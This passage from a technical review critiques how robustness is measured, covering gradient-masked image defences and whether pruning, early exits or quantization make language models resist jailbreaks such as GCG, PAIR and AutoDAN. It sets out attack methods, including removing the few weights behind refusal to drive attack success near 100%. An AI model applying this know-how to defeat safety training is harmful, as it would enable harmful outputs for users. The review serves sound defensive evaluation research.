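| Same, with the gradient averaged over random runs | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

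Most of the apparent robustness came from attacks failing to find adversarial images that existed. Plain PGD, which is older than any attack in AutoAttack, beat the full AutoAttack suite once it had enough steps. The attackers then did better still by replacing CrossMax with a simple mean, making adversarial images on that easier copy and trying them on the real defence. A transferred attack that beats a direct one is a familiar sign that the direct attack is too weak, and here the attackers set up the transfer deliberately.

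### Two tests that would have exposed the problem

Zhang and colleagues identify two existing tests that would have revealed the masking. One is to plot the loss around an image. The tester picks a direction $d_1$ that leads to an adversarial example and a random direction $d_2$ at right angles to it, then computes the loss at points $x+\alpha d_1+\beta d_2$ for many values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A gradient attack should find the adversarial example if the surface slopes steadily towards it, but the surface for this defence was covered in tall spikes.

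They then removed the randomness by using the same noise and shifts for every point. The surface became much smoother, so most of the spikes came from the random preprocessing and not from the network. A substantial local minimum remained, and a gradient attack could still get stuck in it. Averaging the loss over many random runs instead made the broad shape stable and left only small spikes, which suggested that averaging could also make the attack more effective.

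The other test, which Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed earlier, checks the attack on a problem with a known answer. The tester replaces the classifier's last layer with one trained so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original evaluation's attack on the altered model. Any failure must come from the attack, much as with the GPT-2 test cases that Carlini and colleagues had solved by brute force. The attack succeeded only 60% of the time. If the real defence was about as hard to search as the altered model, a completely vulnerable model would have seemed 40% robust.

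Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also checked for gradient masking. They replaced parts of CrossMax in an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model and attacked each variant. The model kept 57.81% accuracy with the full CrossMax rule and 40.62% with a plain mean of the layers' predictions. They reasoned that if CrossMax had been masking gradients by accident, robustness would have collapsed without it, and it did not. But every variant kept the random preprocessing, which could mask gradients in all of them. The comparison also does not show whether the 17-point difference came from resistance or from CrossMax obstructing the attack. Zhang and colleagues could separate the two because they made adversarial images against the variant with the mean and tested them on the full defence.

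Another argument for the defence was that its gradients looked meaningful. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and changed it until the model saw an apple, the result looked like an apple to people too. Many robust models have this property, but Zhang and colleagues note that a model can have it without being robust, as an earlier defence called ME-Net had shown. The loss plots suggest this is possible because an attack that can change an image without limit can follow the broad slope of the loss, while an attack limited to 8 brightness steps has to search among the spikes.

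### An error in the attack

The first version of the re-evaluation made the opposite error, using an attack that was too strong. In November 2024, four members of what became the larger team reported reducing the defence's accuracy almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that their attack had changed the images far more than the rules allowed. It ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each to 8 brightness steps, but measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change reached about 15.8 steps after two rounds and 23.6 after three, and could grow to 160.

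The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from the corrected attack. To avoid this kind of error, they now save the finished adversarial images and test them on the original defence with a separate program. The corrected result still refutes the original claim, though less dramatically. Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that used all 54 layers of the network. That figure is also only an upper bound.

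Fort also objected that some of the successful attacks had changed what the picture showed. At a lecture, he presented two altered images with a short list of labels, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong label as the model, such as "road" for a house. If people also see a road, the model's answer may not be an error. However, two selected images and a short list of labels are weak evidence about the other altered images, and Zhang and colleagues found recognizable changes in only some of their own adversarial images.

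### Guidance and standard attacks

In their 2019 guide, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had already advised designers to state a threat model, attack their own defence adaptively, and check that more steps no longer help. They also recommended counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack, which is stricter than reporting the result for the strongest single attack and much stricter than averaging across attacks. *EMPIR* appeared a year later and reported averages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now rarely takes new ideas, only the persistence to apply known ones until something works or every option has failed. A designer who wants the defence to succeed will find it hard to attack it that persistently.

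AutoAttack, introduced in the 2020 paper on reliable evaluation with diverse parameter-free attacks, leaves fewer choices to the designer. It runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the gradient-free Square Attack. A separate setting for randomized models averages gradients over several runs. Because the settings are standard, researchers can compare defences directly, and a badly chosen step size can no longer make a weak defence look strong.

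AutoAttack cannot work out which parts of a defence to remove. Removing CrossMax from the copy lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, more than any other single change, and thinking of that change required understanding the defence. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack succeeded on 52% of images and the adaptive attacks on more than 85%. A standard suite also creates a selection effect. If researchers keep trying ideas and publish those that score well, some of the published defences will have scored well only because they happen to obstruct that suite. A low score under AutoAttack is therefore good evidence that a defence is weak, but a high score only justifies moving on to adaptive testing.

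According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains robust in practice but scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy and does not carry over to other threat models. Nasr and colleagues judge that the testing of language-model defences is in a worse state than the testing of vision defences was a decade earlier.

### Automating the adaptive attacker

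If evaluations lack persistence, software agents might supply it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built their benchmark to measure whether a language model can attack a defence from start to finish. The model receives the paper describing the defence and the code implementing it, and must produce images that fool the defence. Scoring is easy because anyone can run the images through the classifier.

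Collecting the defences was harder. From more than 600,000 papers, the team found 211 distinct defences with public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the code from only 46 of the papers. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. For most published defences, an outsider checking the claim may therefore have to rebuild the defence first, which can easily go wrong, as the history of Stochastic Activation Pruning shows.

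The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations. The team added 24 simplified defences from a course on evaluating robustness. In March 2025, an agent built on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Since the exercises implement ideas from the same literature in cleaner code, much of the difficulty seems to come from working with untidy research software. Giving the models a published attack on the defence did not significantly improve their results, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out an attack even with an explanation of it.

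These scores are a poor guide to later agents, which have become much better at long software tasks. Agents that scored higher would make adaptive testing take less work and let people other than a defence's designers do it routinely. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack on the benchmark does not prove that the best version of a defence is broken, because they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings. A failed attack is even weaker evidence that a defence is robust, because the best agent of March 2025 failed on 79% of the real implementations, and researchers had already broken several of the defences in the collection.

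## Pruned Llama 2 models and their resistance to jailbreaks

No attack on language models is as dependable as PGD is on an ordinary image classifier, so a claim of added resistance is harder to check. Hasan and colleagues' claim that pruning adds resistance deserves a close look because they avoided some of the mistakes made with the image defences. They checked that the pruned models were still competent, attacked them directly as well as with fixed prompts, and looked inside them for a mechanism.

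The researchers removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, of three models with 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2). They did no further training. They then wrote 225 harmful tasks in five categories, such as hate speech and cybercrime, and put each task into ten hand-written templates, making 2,250 prompts. Llama 2's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across the categories. Vicuna's rose less, and Mistral's hardly changed. Llama 2 refused most often at 20% pruning, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model.

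### How WANDA chooses weights

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced WANDA, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the signals that reach it, $|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.5 and 2, and their typical inputs are 100 and 1. Pruning by weight size alone would delete the 0.5 and change the output by about 50. WANDA would delete the 2 and change the output by about 2. This difference matters in large language models because a few of their activations are about 100 times larger than the rest.

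Sun and colleagues estimated the signal sizes by running 128 passages of web text through the model. After their method removed half the weights, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 56.24% on seven standard tasks, compared with 59.71% before pruning and 51.14% after pruning by weight size.

Nothing in the score refers to refusal, so a weight that refusals depend on survives only if it also matters for the sample text.

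### Competence and the judge

The pruned Llama 2 models did about as well as the original on most benchmarks. The table includes the two benchmarks with the largest losses at 30% pruning: GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and AltQA, which asks for a number stated in a long document.

| Llama 2 Chat | Original | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge (%) | 48.32 | 48.10 | 47.49 | 47.04 |
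| GSM8K (%) | 19.71 | 17.82 | 18.20 | 15.47 |
| AltQA (%) | 52.19 | 52.63 | 51.97 | 48.68 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.943 | 7.019 | 7.158 | 7.259 |

The scoring also keeps one form of competence loss from being mistaken for jailbreak resistance. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge to classify each response as a refusal, an incomplete answer or a correct answer. The team counted incomplete answers, meaning attempts that were irrelevant, inadequate or wrong, as successful jailbreaks, so nonsense from a pruned model that tried to help raised its measured jailbreak rate.

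Another form of competence loss could still raise the refusal rate. The templates ask the model to follow an elaborate story or play a character while it answers. A model that loses track of the story may respond to the bare request, and Llama 2 almost always refuses bare requests. The benchmarks do not test whether a model can stay in character. The team's example is some evidence against this explanation, because the pruned model began its refusal with the character's name and kept some of his tone. A better check would be to put harmless tasks into the same templates and see whether the pruned model still follows them.

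The judge agreed with the hand labels on all 59 validation examples. With so few examples, its error rate could still be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper limit), which is not small compared with a gain of 8.5%. Such errors would matter only if they were more common for one model, original or pruned, than for the other. The validation examples included responses from both models, which makes a large imbalance less likely.

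### Ten templates

The 2,250 prompts share ten templates, each supplying a tenth of the total, so they are not independent. If they were, chance alone would move the difference between two refusal rates by only about 1.5 percentage points, far less than a gain of 8.5 points. But if one template worked on every task before pruning and on 15% of tasks afterwards, refusals would rise by 8.5 points with the other nine templates unchanged, and an attacker could use one of those nine. A breakdown by task category cannot reveal this, because every category uses all ten templates.

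The team also did not rewrite the templates after seeing how the pruned models responded, so the results may understate the pruned models' vulnerability more than the original's. However, they based the templates on earlier jailbreak research and did not optimize them on Llama 2's weights, so pruning is less likely to break them by accident than to break a suffix that GCG has tuned token by token.

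Choosing the best version also inflates the gain a little, because some of that version's advantage is usually luck when a team uses the same prompts to pick it and to measure its advantage. Hasan and colleagues tried pruning all the layers, only the attention layers, or only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. The attention-only version at 20% pruning refused most often.

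They then repeated the test with harmful requests from AdvBench, the collection published with GCG. Out of 5,720 prompts, the original Llama 2 refused 5,699, and the versions pruned by 10%, 20% and 30% refused 5,704, 5,706 and 5,695. That leaves 21, 16, 14 and 25 prompts not refused. The team notes that refusals again peaked at 20% pruning, but that model differs from the original by only seven responses, and a two-proportion z-test gives $p\approx0.24$. The largest difference, between 20% and 30% pruning, gives only $p\approx0.08$. These tests treat the prompts as independent, which overstates the evidence. The original model already refused 99.6% of the prompts, so this test had almost no room to show an improvement.

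### Ten requests under direct attack

A direct attack avoids the problem of static prompts. Hasan and colleagues ran GCG separately on the original Llama 2 and on each pruned version, with 500 steps per request, and labelled the answers by hand. This was the right design, and pruning, unlike rounding, leaves GCG a usable gradient. But they had only enough computing power to test the first ten AdvBench requests.

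| Llama 2 Chat | Original | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned | 40% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG successes out of 10 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reported p-value against the original | – | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

They concluded that pruning by 30% brings a statistically significant improvement. Their p-values match a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between two rates by its estimated standard error. Four successes in ten against none gives a pooled rate of 0.2, so

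$$z=\frac{0.4-0}{\sqrt{0.2\times0.8\times\left(\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{10}\right)}}\approx2.24,\qquad p\approx0.025.$$

This test relies on an approximation that works for large samples, and here the expected number of successes is only two per model. Fisher's exact test counts the possibilities instead. If pruning made no difference, the four successes would be scattered at random over the 20 attempts, and the chance that all four fall on the original model is

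$$\binom{10}{4}\Big/\binom{20}{4}=\frac{210}{4845}\approx0.043.$$

An equally extreme result in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.087.

Every model faced the same ten requests, so the models can also be compared request by request. Four requests changed from success to failure, and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the two-sided probability of all four going the same way would be $2\times(1/2)^4=0.125$.

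The team also compared four pruned models with the original, which made a striking result more likely to arise by chance. The usual simple correction, multiplying the p-value by four, raises the result of Fisher's test from 0.087 to about 0.35. A chi-squared test of whether all five models could share one success rate gives $p\approx0.15$, though this too is approximate with so few requests.

Zero successes in ten is compatible with a fairly vulnerable model. The 95% upper limit is the rate $q$ at which ten failures in a row would have a probability of only 2.5%:

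$$(1-q)^{10}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx0.31.$$

For the original model, four successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 12% to 74%. The two ranges overlap, so 30% pruning may have improved resistance a lot, a little or not at all.

The pattern across pruning levels is also odd. Resistance to the templates improved most at 20% pruning, yet GCG succeeded as often there as on the original model. GCG never succeeded at 30%, but the templates worked better there than before pruning. Hasan and colleagues suggest that GCG is a more efficient attack, so resisting it takes more regularization. That would explain why resistance to GCG peaked at a higher pruning level, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and GCG was back to four successes in ten at 40%. Across the four pruned models, GCG succeeded in 13 of 40 attempts (32.5%), close to its 40% rate on the original.

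### What attention and perplexity can show

The team proposes that pruning makes Llama 2 less easily distracted by a template. They measured the entropy of its attention, which is low when each token concentrates on a few others, and found that pruning lowered it. They also devised a measure called IgnoreJailbreak, which divides the tokens of each prompt into those of the harmful task and those of the surrounding template:

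$$\text{IgnoreJailbreak}=\frac{\text{attention from task tokens to task tokens}}{\text{all attention from task tokens}}$$

Both sums run over all prompts, layers and attention heads. The measure rose with pruning and peaked at 20%, as the refusal rate did.

This is evidence that pruning changes how the model processes these prompts, but it doesn't show that the change causes refusals. With only three levels of pruning, a measure unrelated to safety would have about a one in three chance of peaking at the same level. But entropy levelled off at 20% pruning while the refusal rate fell at 30%, so sharper attention alone cannot be enough. Greater attention to the harmful task might also help a model answer it. A direct test would be to sharpen attention in the unpruned model and count refusals.

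The perplexity evidence has a similar limit. The team calculated perplexity for the prompts, not the responses, so a high value means that the model assigns the template a low probability, but not that it will refuse. Matching the requests by their perplexity without a template removes any uniform rise caused by pruning. It doesn't remove the effect of any extra damage on long or unusual text, which would look the same as the model getting better at detecting artificial wording.

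GCG can test this mechanism because its suffixes are usually strings of odd tokens that no person would write. A model that resists artificial wording should do especially well against them. But GCG succeeded on four of ten requests against both the original model and the 20% pruned model, which the team used for its perplexity analysis. This result doesn't support the mechanism, though ten requests are too few to rule it out.

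Hasan and colleagues also tested regularization in a much simpler model, linear regression with correlated inputs. After they pruned 30% of the coefficients with WANDA, the error on new data was significantly lower in nine of twelve settings, though never by more than about 2%. WANDA can evidently act as a regularizer, but this result is weak evidence that regularization explains refusals in a chat model.

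### Why the safest model gained the most

Llama 2 had the most safety training and gained the most resistance from pruning, while Mistral had the least resistance and gained almost none. This fits the team's account, since pruning can hardly help refusals generalize in a model that seldom refuses. But it also fits the possibility that pruned models lose track of the story around the request, in which case Llama 2 would refuse the bare request and Mistral would answer it.

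The benchmark results suggest a third explanation, that pruning changed some models more than others, and fixed templates should stop working more often on a model that has changed more. Pruning 20% of the attention weights raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 3.1% for Llama 2 and 2.7% for Vicuna, but it barely disturbed Mistral, where the rise was 0.05%. The models' gains in refusal follow the same order. With only three models, this match could easily be a coincidence, but so could the match between gains in refusal and initial safety.

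The reversal at 30% is just as ambiguous. As the team believes, moderate pruning may regularize the model and heavier pruning may damage its safety training. Alternatively, light pruning may disrupt how the model handles the templates before heavier pruning begins to remove refusal. Testing each pruned model with templates rewritten for it would help to decide between these explanations.

### Heavier pruning and the weights behind refusal

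Later work on WANDA suggests the opposite. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights from Llama 2 Chat and Llama 3 Instruct and attacked the models with GCG suffixes they had computed in advance.

| Success of precomputed suffixes (%) | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 1 |
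| WANDA, scored on ordinary instructions | 24 | 13 |
| WANDA, scored on harmful requests and refusals | 13 | 4 |

Nobody adapted the suffixes to the pruned models, so the tests would, if anything, understate how vulnerable those models are. This makes a rise in attack success better evidence than a fall would have been. The main weakness is the judge, which counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. A model that has lost half its weights may produce more answers that are neither refusals nor useful. The results don't contradict those of Hasan and colleagues, who pruned less and only in the attention layers, and who also found harm from pruning too much. They do show that the sample text matters, since WANDA kept more of the weights that refusals use when the text contained refusals.

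Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to a shift in the "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Quantization left this direction almost unchanged, with cosine similarities to the original of at least 0.99, while pruning moved it. However, a larger shift did not mean a greater loss of safety. In both Llama 2 and Llama 3, the direction moved further in the safer pruned version. The similarity for Llama 2 was 0.54 when pruned with ordinary sample text and 0.35 when pruned with refusals, and for Llama 3 it was 0.90 and 0.73.

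Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that refusals need. For each weight they estimated how much the loss on a set of refusals would change if the weight were zero:

$$I(W_{ij})=\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

They then excluded the weights that also scored highly on ordinary instructions. Removing the rest, less than 3% of Llama 2 Chat's weights, raised attack success to close to 100%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Pruning that happens to remove these weights can therefore destroy refusal while lowering benchmark scores only moderately.

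Wei and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, removing the weights that mattered least for refusals. This made Llama 2 slightly harder to attack, which gives Hasan and colleagues some support. One of the attacks changed the sampling settings and took five answers per request. It needs no text tuned to a particular model, so poor transfer cannot explain why it succeeded less often. Results with precomputed suffixes varied more, and Wei and colleagues warn that suffixes found on the original model may not transfer to the modified one. Removing weights at random made the model less safe and less accurate.

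They also found that the weights for safety and for general ability overlap more in the attention layers than in the MLPs. WANDA keeps weights that matter for its sample text, so in the attention layers it should also keep many of the refusal weights. This could explain why Hasan and colleagues got better results from pruning attention than MLPs, but it only explains why refusal would survive pruning, not why it would improve.

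Other pruning methods are designed to preserve refusals. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports refusal rates up to 50% higher than a standard pruning method achieves with the same amount of compute. This compares two pruning methods, so it gives no reason to expect a pruned model to refuse more than the original.

### Skipping layers

Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, ran a larger direct attack on models shortened in a different way. They added small trained modules to 32-layer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models so that the models could answer after layer 15, 18 or 21, and left the original weights unchanged. They ran GCG separately on each exit for 150 steps, using 50 requests from AdvBench and 50 from HarmBench, another standard collection.

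For Llama 2, stopping after layer 15 lowered the success rate from 44% to 36% on HarmBench and from 54% to 46% on AdvBench. Each difference is four requests out of 50, which could easily be due to chance ($p\approx0.4$ by a z-test), while Llama 3's success rate changed much more.

| Llama 3 (%) | Layer 15 | Layer 18 | Layer 21 | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success, HarmBench | 4 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
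| GCG success, AdvBench | 2 | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| MMLU | 31.0 | 61.4 | 62.6 | 62.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 51.9 | 58.1 | 63.5 | 79.2 |

The fall from 28% to 4% is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, $p\approx0.002$). Loss of competence is a much more likely explanation. When it exited after layer 15, the model scored 31.0% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Najmuldeen and Mousavi link the apparent robustness of Llama 3's early exits to the model's limited ability at that depth. Resistance at the exit after layer 18 is harder to dismiss as competence loss, because that exit matches the full model on MMLU, though it still scores well below it on HellaSwag.

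They also argue that the early exits are not simply broken, partly because adding the attack suffixes to benchmark questions had little effect on most scores. That test shows whether a suffix damages the model, but not whether an early exit could have written a useful harmful answer in the first place.

Search failure may also contribute. GCG's final loss after layer 15 was about three times as high as on the full Llama 3 model, so the attack had come much less close to making the model agree. A longer search, or suffixes found on the full model, might do better. It is also unclear what the experiment measures, because the paper calls the starting models "pretrained" in one place and "safety-aligned" in another. A model without safety training has few refusals for an attack to overcome, so its failures would mostly reflect limited ability.

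### Pruning aimed at harmful answers

The largest reported gains come from methods that remove weights for their role in harmful answers. With the targeted method in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, attack success rates on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 53.2% to 17.5% for GCG, from 54.0% to 21.8% for PAIR and from 45.7% to 0.67% for AutoDAN. The paper describes the attacks as targeting the original Mistral and does not mention repeating the search for prompts on the pruned model. If the researchers reused the original prompts, part of the fall may be because those prompts transferred poorly to the pruned model.

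The effect of pruning on attack transfer seems to depend on how much of the model is removed. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), moderate pruning of a stand-in for a small language model sometimes made attacks transfer better to the full model, while heavy pruning made them transfer substantially worse. The targeted method removes only about 3% of all parameters, so transfer failure may account for a modest part of its result.

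The pruned Mistral also refused 46.0% of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 22.7% before pruning, so some of its resistance came from refusing more requests of all kinds. A Llama 3 variant, however, refused fewer of these harmless requests after pruning (24.3%, down from 43.0%), and GCG's success rate still fell from 58.2% to 23.3%.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, provide the best evidence that removing weights can reduce harmful output under attack. They used a signed version of the score from the 2024 study to find weights that help a model write harmful answers, and spared those important for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters sharply reduced harmful answers in Llama 3.1 and two Qwen models. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size did not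 reproduce the effect.

Their main attacks needed no search for a clever prompt. One started the model's answer with a compliant opening, and another disabled refusal by removing the weights responsible for it. Harmfulness fell under each attack and under the two combined, and a failed search cannot explain the drop. The judge scored how specific and useful an answer was, so gibberish did not count as a successful attack.

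The pruned models mainly lost the ability to write harmful answers. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in a pruned model, it often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, although it kept most of its general ability. In the four-part split, this is competence loss confined largely to harmful answers, which is useful protection but different from a stronger tendency to refuse. The pruned models also refused more harmless requests for financial advice. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to produce harmful answers, though some of the new answers had the form of harmful instructions without the substance.

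## Quantized Vicuna under transferred and direct attacks

Several of the gains reported for pruned models may come partly from prompts tuned on the original model. *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) allows an estimate of how large this effect can be for quantization. The study attacked the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna and tried the resulting prompts on two quantized versions, then ran the attacks directly on one of these.

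They made that version with AWQ and the other with GPTQ, two common methods that use a small sample of text to decide how to round a trained model's weights. AWQ relies on the same observation as the pruning method WANDA, that weights matter more when their inputs are large. It scales such weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down to match, which reduces their relative rounding error. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error so far. AWQ involves no retraining, although the paper classes it as quantization-aware training. Both methods leave the activations unrounded, so the quantization shift found in image classifiers does not apply here in the same form.

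The 56 requests are "How to" questions on seven topics, each at eight levels of severity. Belkhiter and colleagues asked them plainly, with a misleading context in front, and inside a role-playing story. They also used PAP, in which a language model rewrites each request with persuasion techniques such as an appeal to authority. They averaged the PAP results over three techniques. PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG search for a prompt that works on a particular model. PAIR ran five parallel attempts of five rounds each. The table gives success as judged by people.

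| Human-judged success (%) | Original | Same prompts on GPTQ | Same prompts on AWQ | New search on AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 33.9 | 39.3 | 44.6 | – |
| Misleading context | 30.6 | 30.4 | 28.6 | – |
| Role play | 69.6 | 62.5 | 69.6 | – |
| PAP | 80.4 | 73.2 | 67.3 | – |
| PAIR | 94.6 | 64.3 | 66.1 | 85.7 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 92.9 |
| GCG | 92.9 | 48.2 | 42.9 | 66.1 |

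With transferred prompts alone, AWQ seems to make the model much more resistant, by 28 to 50 percentage points. Let $O$ be the success rate on the original, $T$ the rate for the same prompts on the AWQ model and $D$ the rate for a new search on the AWQ model. The share of the apparent gain that disappears under direct attack is

$$\frac{D-T}{O-T}.$$

This share is $(85.7-66.1)/(94.6-66.1)$, or about 69%, for PAIR, about 75% for AutoDAN and about 46% for GCG. These shares are minimums if the human scores are right, because the direct attacks may also have missed prompts that would have worked.

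GPTQ's results with transferred prompts are within three requests of AWQ's, so searching for new prompts directly against GPTQ would probably have recovered much of the difference, as it did for AWQ. The study cannot confirm this because it did not run PAIR, AutoDAN or GCG directly on GPTQ.

Some of the drop under transfer may not be due to quantization. PAIR keeps prompts that worked on the original model. If the model samples its answers at random, some of those prompts worked by luck and would fail on a second try, even on the original. The 94.6% on the original model includes these lucky successes, while the 66.1% on the quantized model comes from fresh answers. Running the saved prompts on the original again would have measured this effect, but the paper reports no such test.

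### Prompts that involved no search

The plain requests, misleading contexts and role-playing stories were not tuned on either model, so transferred and direct attacks are the same for these prompts, and the paper's two AWQ tables give identical results for them. Across the three types, about 75 of 168 attempts succeeded on the original model and 80 on the AWQ model. If AWQ had strengthened refusal in general, plain requests should have succeeded less often, but 25 succeeded on the AWQ model, compared with 19 on the original.

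PAP is an exception. Its results are also identical in the two tables, so the team evidently reused the same rewritten requests. Success fell by 13 points, but the share of responses without a refusal phrase fell only from 66.1% to 63.1%. The AWQ model therefore refused only slightly more often, and most of the fall in success seems to come from answers that people found less compliant or less useful, which looks more like a loss of competence than resistance.

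### What remains after the direct attack

Direct attacks still succeeded less often against the AWQ model than against the original, by 8.9 percentage points for PAIR, 7.1 for AutoDAN and 26.8 for GCG. Both models faced the same requests, so the best test would count the requests whose outcome differed between them. The paper gives only totals, but these limit what that count could be.

PAIR failed on 3 requests against the original and 8 against the AWQ model. If all 3 original failures recurred, 5 other requests changed from success to failure, and an exact paired test gives $p\approx0.06$. If none recurred, 8 requests changed from success to failure and 3 changed the other way, which gives $p\approx0.23$. AutoDAN failed on no requests against the original and 4 against the AWQ model, so all 4 changed from success to failure, and $p=0.125$. Neither gap is clearly more than noise, although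 a modest real gain is also possible.

The GCG gap, by contrast, is unlikely to be due to chance. GCG failed on 4 requests against the original model and 19 against the AWQ model. The case least favourable to a real difference is that no request failed against both, so 19 changed from success to failure and 4 changed the other way. Even then, $p\approx0.003$.

That test accounts for chance in the choice of requests but not in the GCG search. How much results vary between searches depends on whether GCG optimizes a separate suffix for each request or one suffix for all of them. *MixAT* (2025), which proposes a training method to resist jailbreaks, reports three GCG runs on a 4-bit version of Zephyr 7B, a chat model that is easy to jailbreak. Success rates were 85%, 92.5% and 95%, so a gap of 27 points would be unusual when each request gets its own suffix. The spread can be much wider with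 shared suffixes. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimized each prompt on 20 requests and tested it on 200. On Llama 3, the model used for optimization, a slightly adapted GCG succeeded 31.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points over three runs.

Belkhiter and colleagues call GCG a universal attack but don't say whether one suffix served all 56 requests. If it did, the whole gap could come from chance differences between two suffix searches.

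### Three explanations for the GCG gap

The AWQ model may really resist GCG better. It could have become more sensitive to GCG's odd strings of tokens without refusing plain requests more often. The paper also reports that attacks succeeded less often on more harmful requests, and that this pattern was clearer after quantization. If the extra failures were mostly on the most harmful requests, refusal would be a more likely cause than general damage to the model.

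But the requests are poorly suited to this question. The paper's scale defines its four lower levels as legal and ethical, so the model has no reason to refuse half of the requests, such as one for instructions on making an espresso. Yet people counted only 19 of the 56 plain requests to the original model as successes, and the paper does not explain what counted as success on a harmless request.

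Poor gradients are another possible cause. GCG recovered less of its lost success than PAIR and AutoDAN, which need no gradients, as would be expected if GCG's gradients were poor. AWQ rounds only the weights, so exact gradients are still possible, and Agnihotri and colleagues obtained them through a 4-bit model of this type. But software for running quantized models often cannot compute gradients, so an attacker may need a workaround. A rough gradient would probably slow GCG more than stop it, because GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps.

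The third explanation is that GCG searched more slowly and stopped too early. Longer runs would close a gap with this cause, and the attack's final loss would show how close it came to succeeding.

The paper does not report enough to decide between these explanations. It gives no bit width for either quantized model, no number of GCG steps, no losses and no repeated runs, and it does not describe how the team computed gradients through the AWQ model. The 27 points are therefore an upper estimate of the resistance AWQ added against GCG in this test, and search failure could account for all of them.

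### The judges disagree about the direction

Belkhiter and colleagues also scored the responses with a keyword rule and with a GPT model that labelled each one as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

| Success on Vicuna 13B (%) | Original | Same prompts on AWQ | New search on AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, keyword rule | 92.9 | 58.9 | 98.2 |
| PAIR, GPT judge (full compliance) | 60.7 | 28.6 | 67.9 |
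| AutoDAN, keyword rule | 98.2 | 46.4 | 94.6 |
| AutoDAN, GPT judge (full compliance) | 23.2 | 23.2 | 17.9 |
| GCG, keyword rule | 100 | 53.6 | 71.4 |
| GCG, GPT judge (full compliance) | 41.1 | 62.5 | 26.8 |

For PAIR, people counted a small gain in resistance when the AWQ model was attacked directly, but both automatic judges scored that attack slightly higher than the attack on the original model. This disagreement is another reason not to rely on the gain.

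AutoDAN's results depend heavily on the standard for success. Human raters counted all 56 responses from the original model as successes, while the GPT judge rated only 13 as fully compliant. The judge also rated 13 responses from the AWQ model as fully compliant when it was given the same prompts, so under this stricter standard the transferred attack succeeded as often as the original.

The GCG scores are the hardest to reconcile. A new search on the AWQ model worked better than the old prompts according to human raters and the keyword rule, but worse according to the GPT judge, which put full compliance at 62.5% for the old prompts and 26.8% for the new search. The 62.5% may be a mistake in the paper, since human raters counted only 42.9% for the same responses. But the GPT judge's looser measure, which seems to include partial compliance, is also higher for the old prompts (83.9%) than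 for the new search (75.0%). If the GPT judge is right, a transferred attack beat a direct one, which in image classifiers was a standard sign that the direct attack was failing. If the human raters are right, the direct attack was at least the better of the two. Settling this would require reading the responses, not just the totals.

### Transfer between unmodified models

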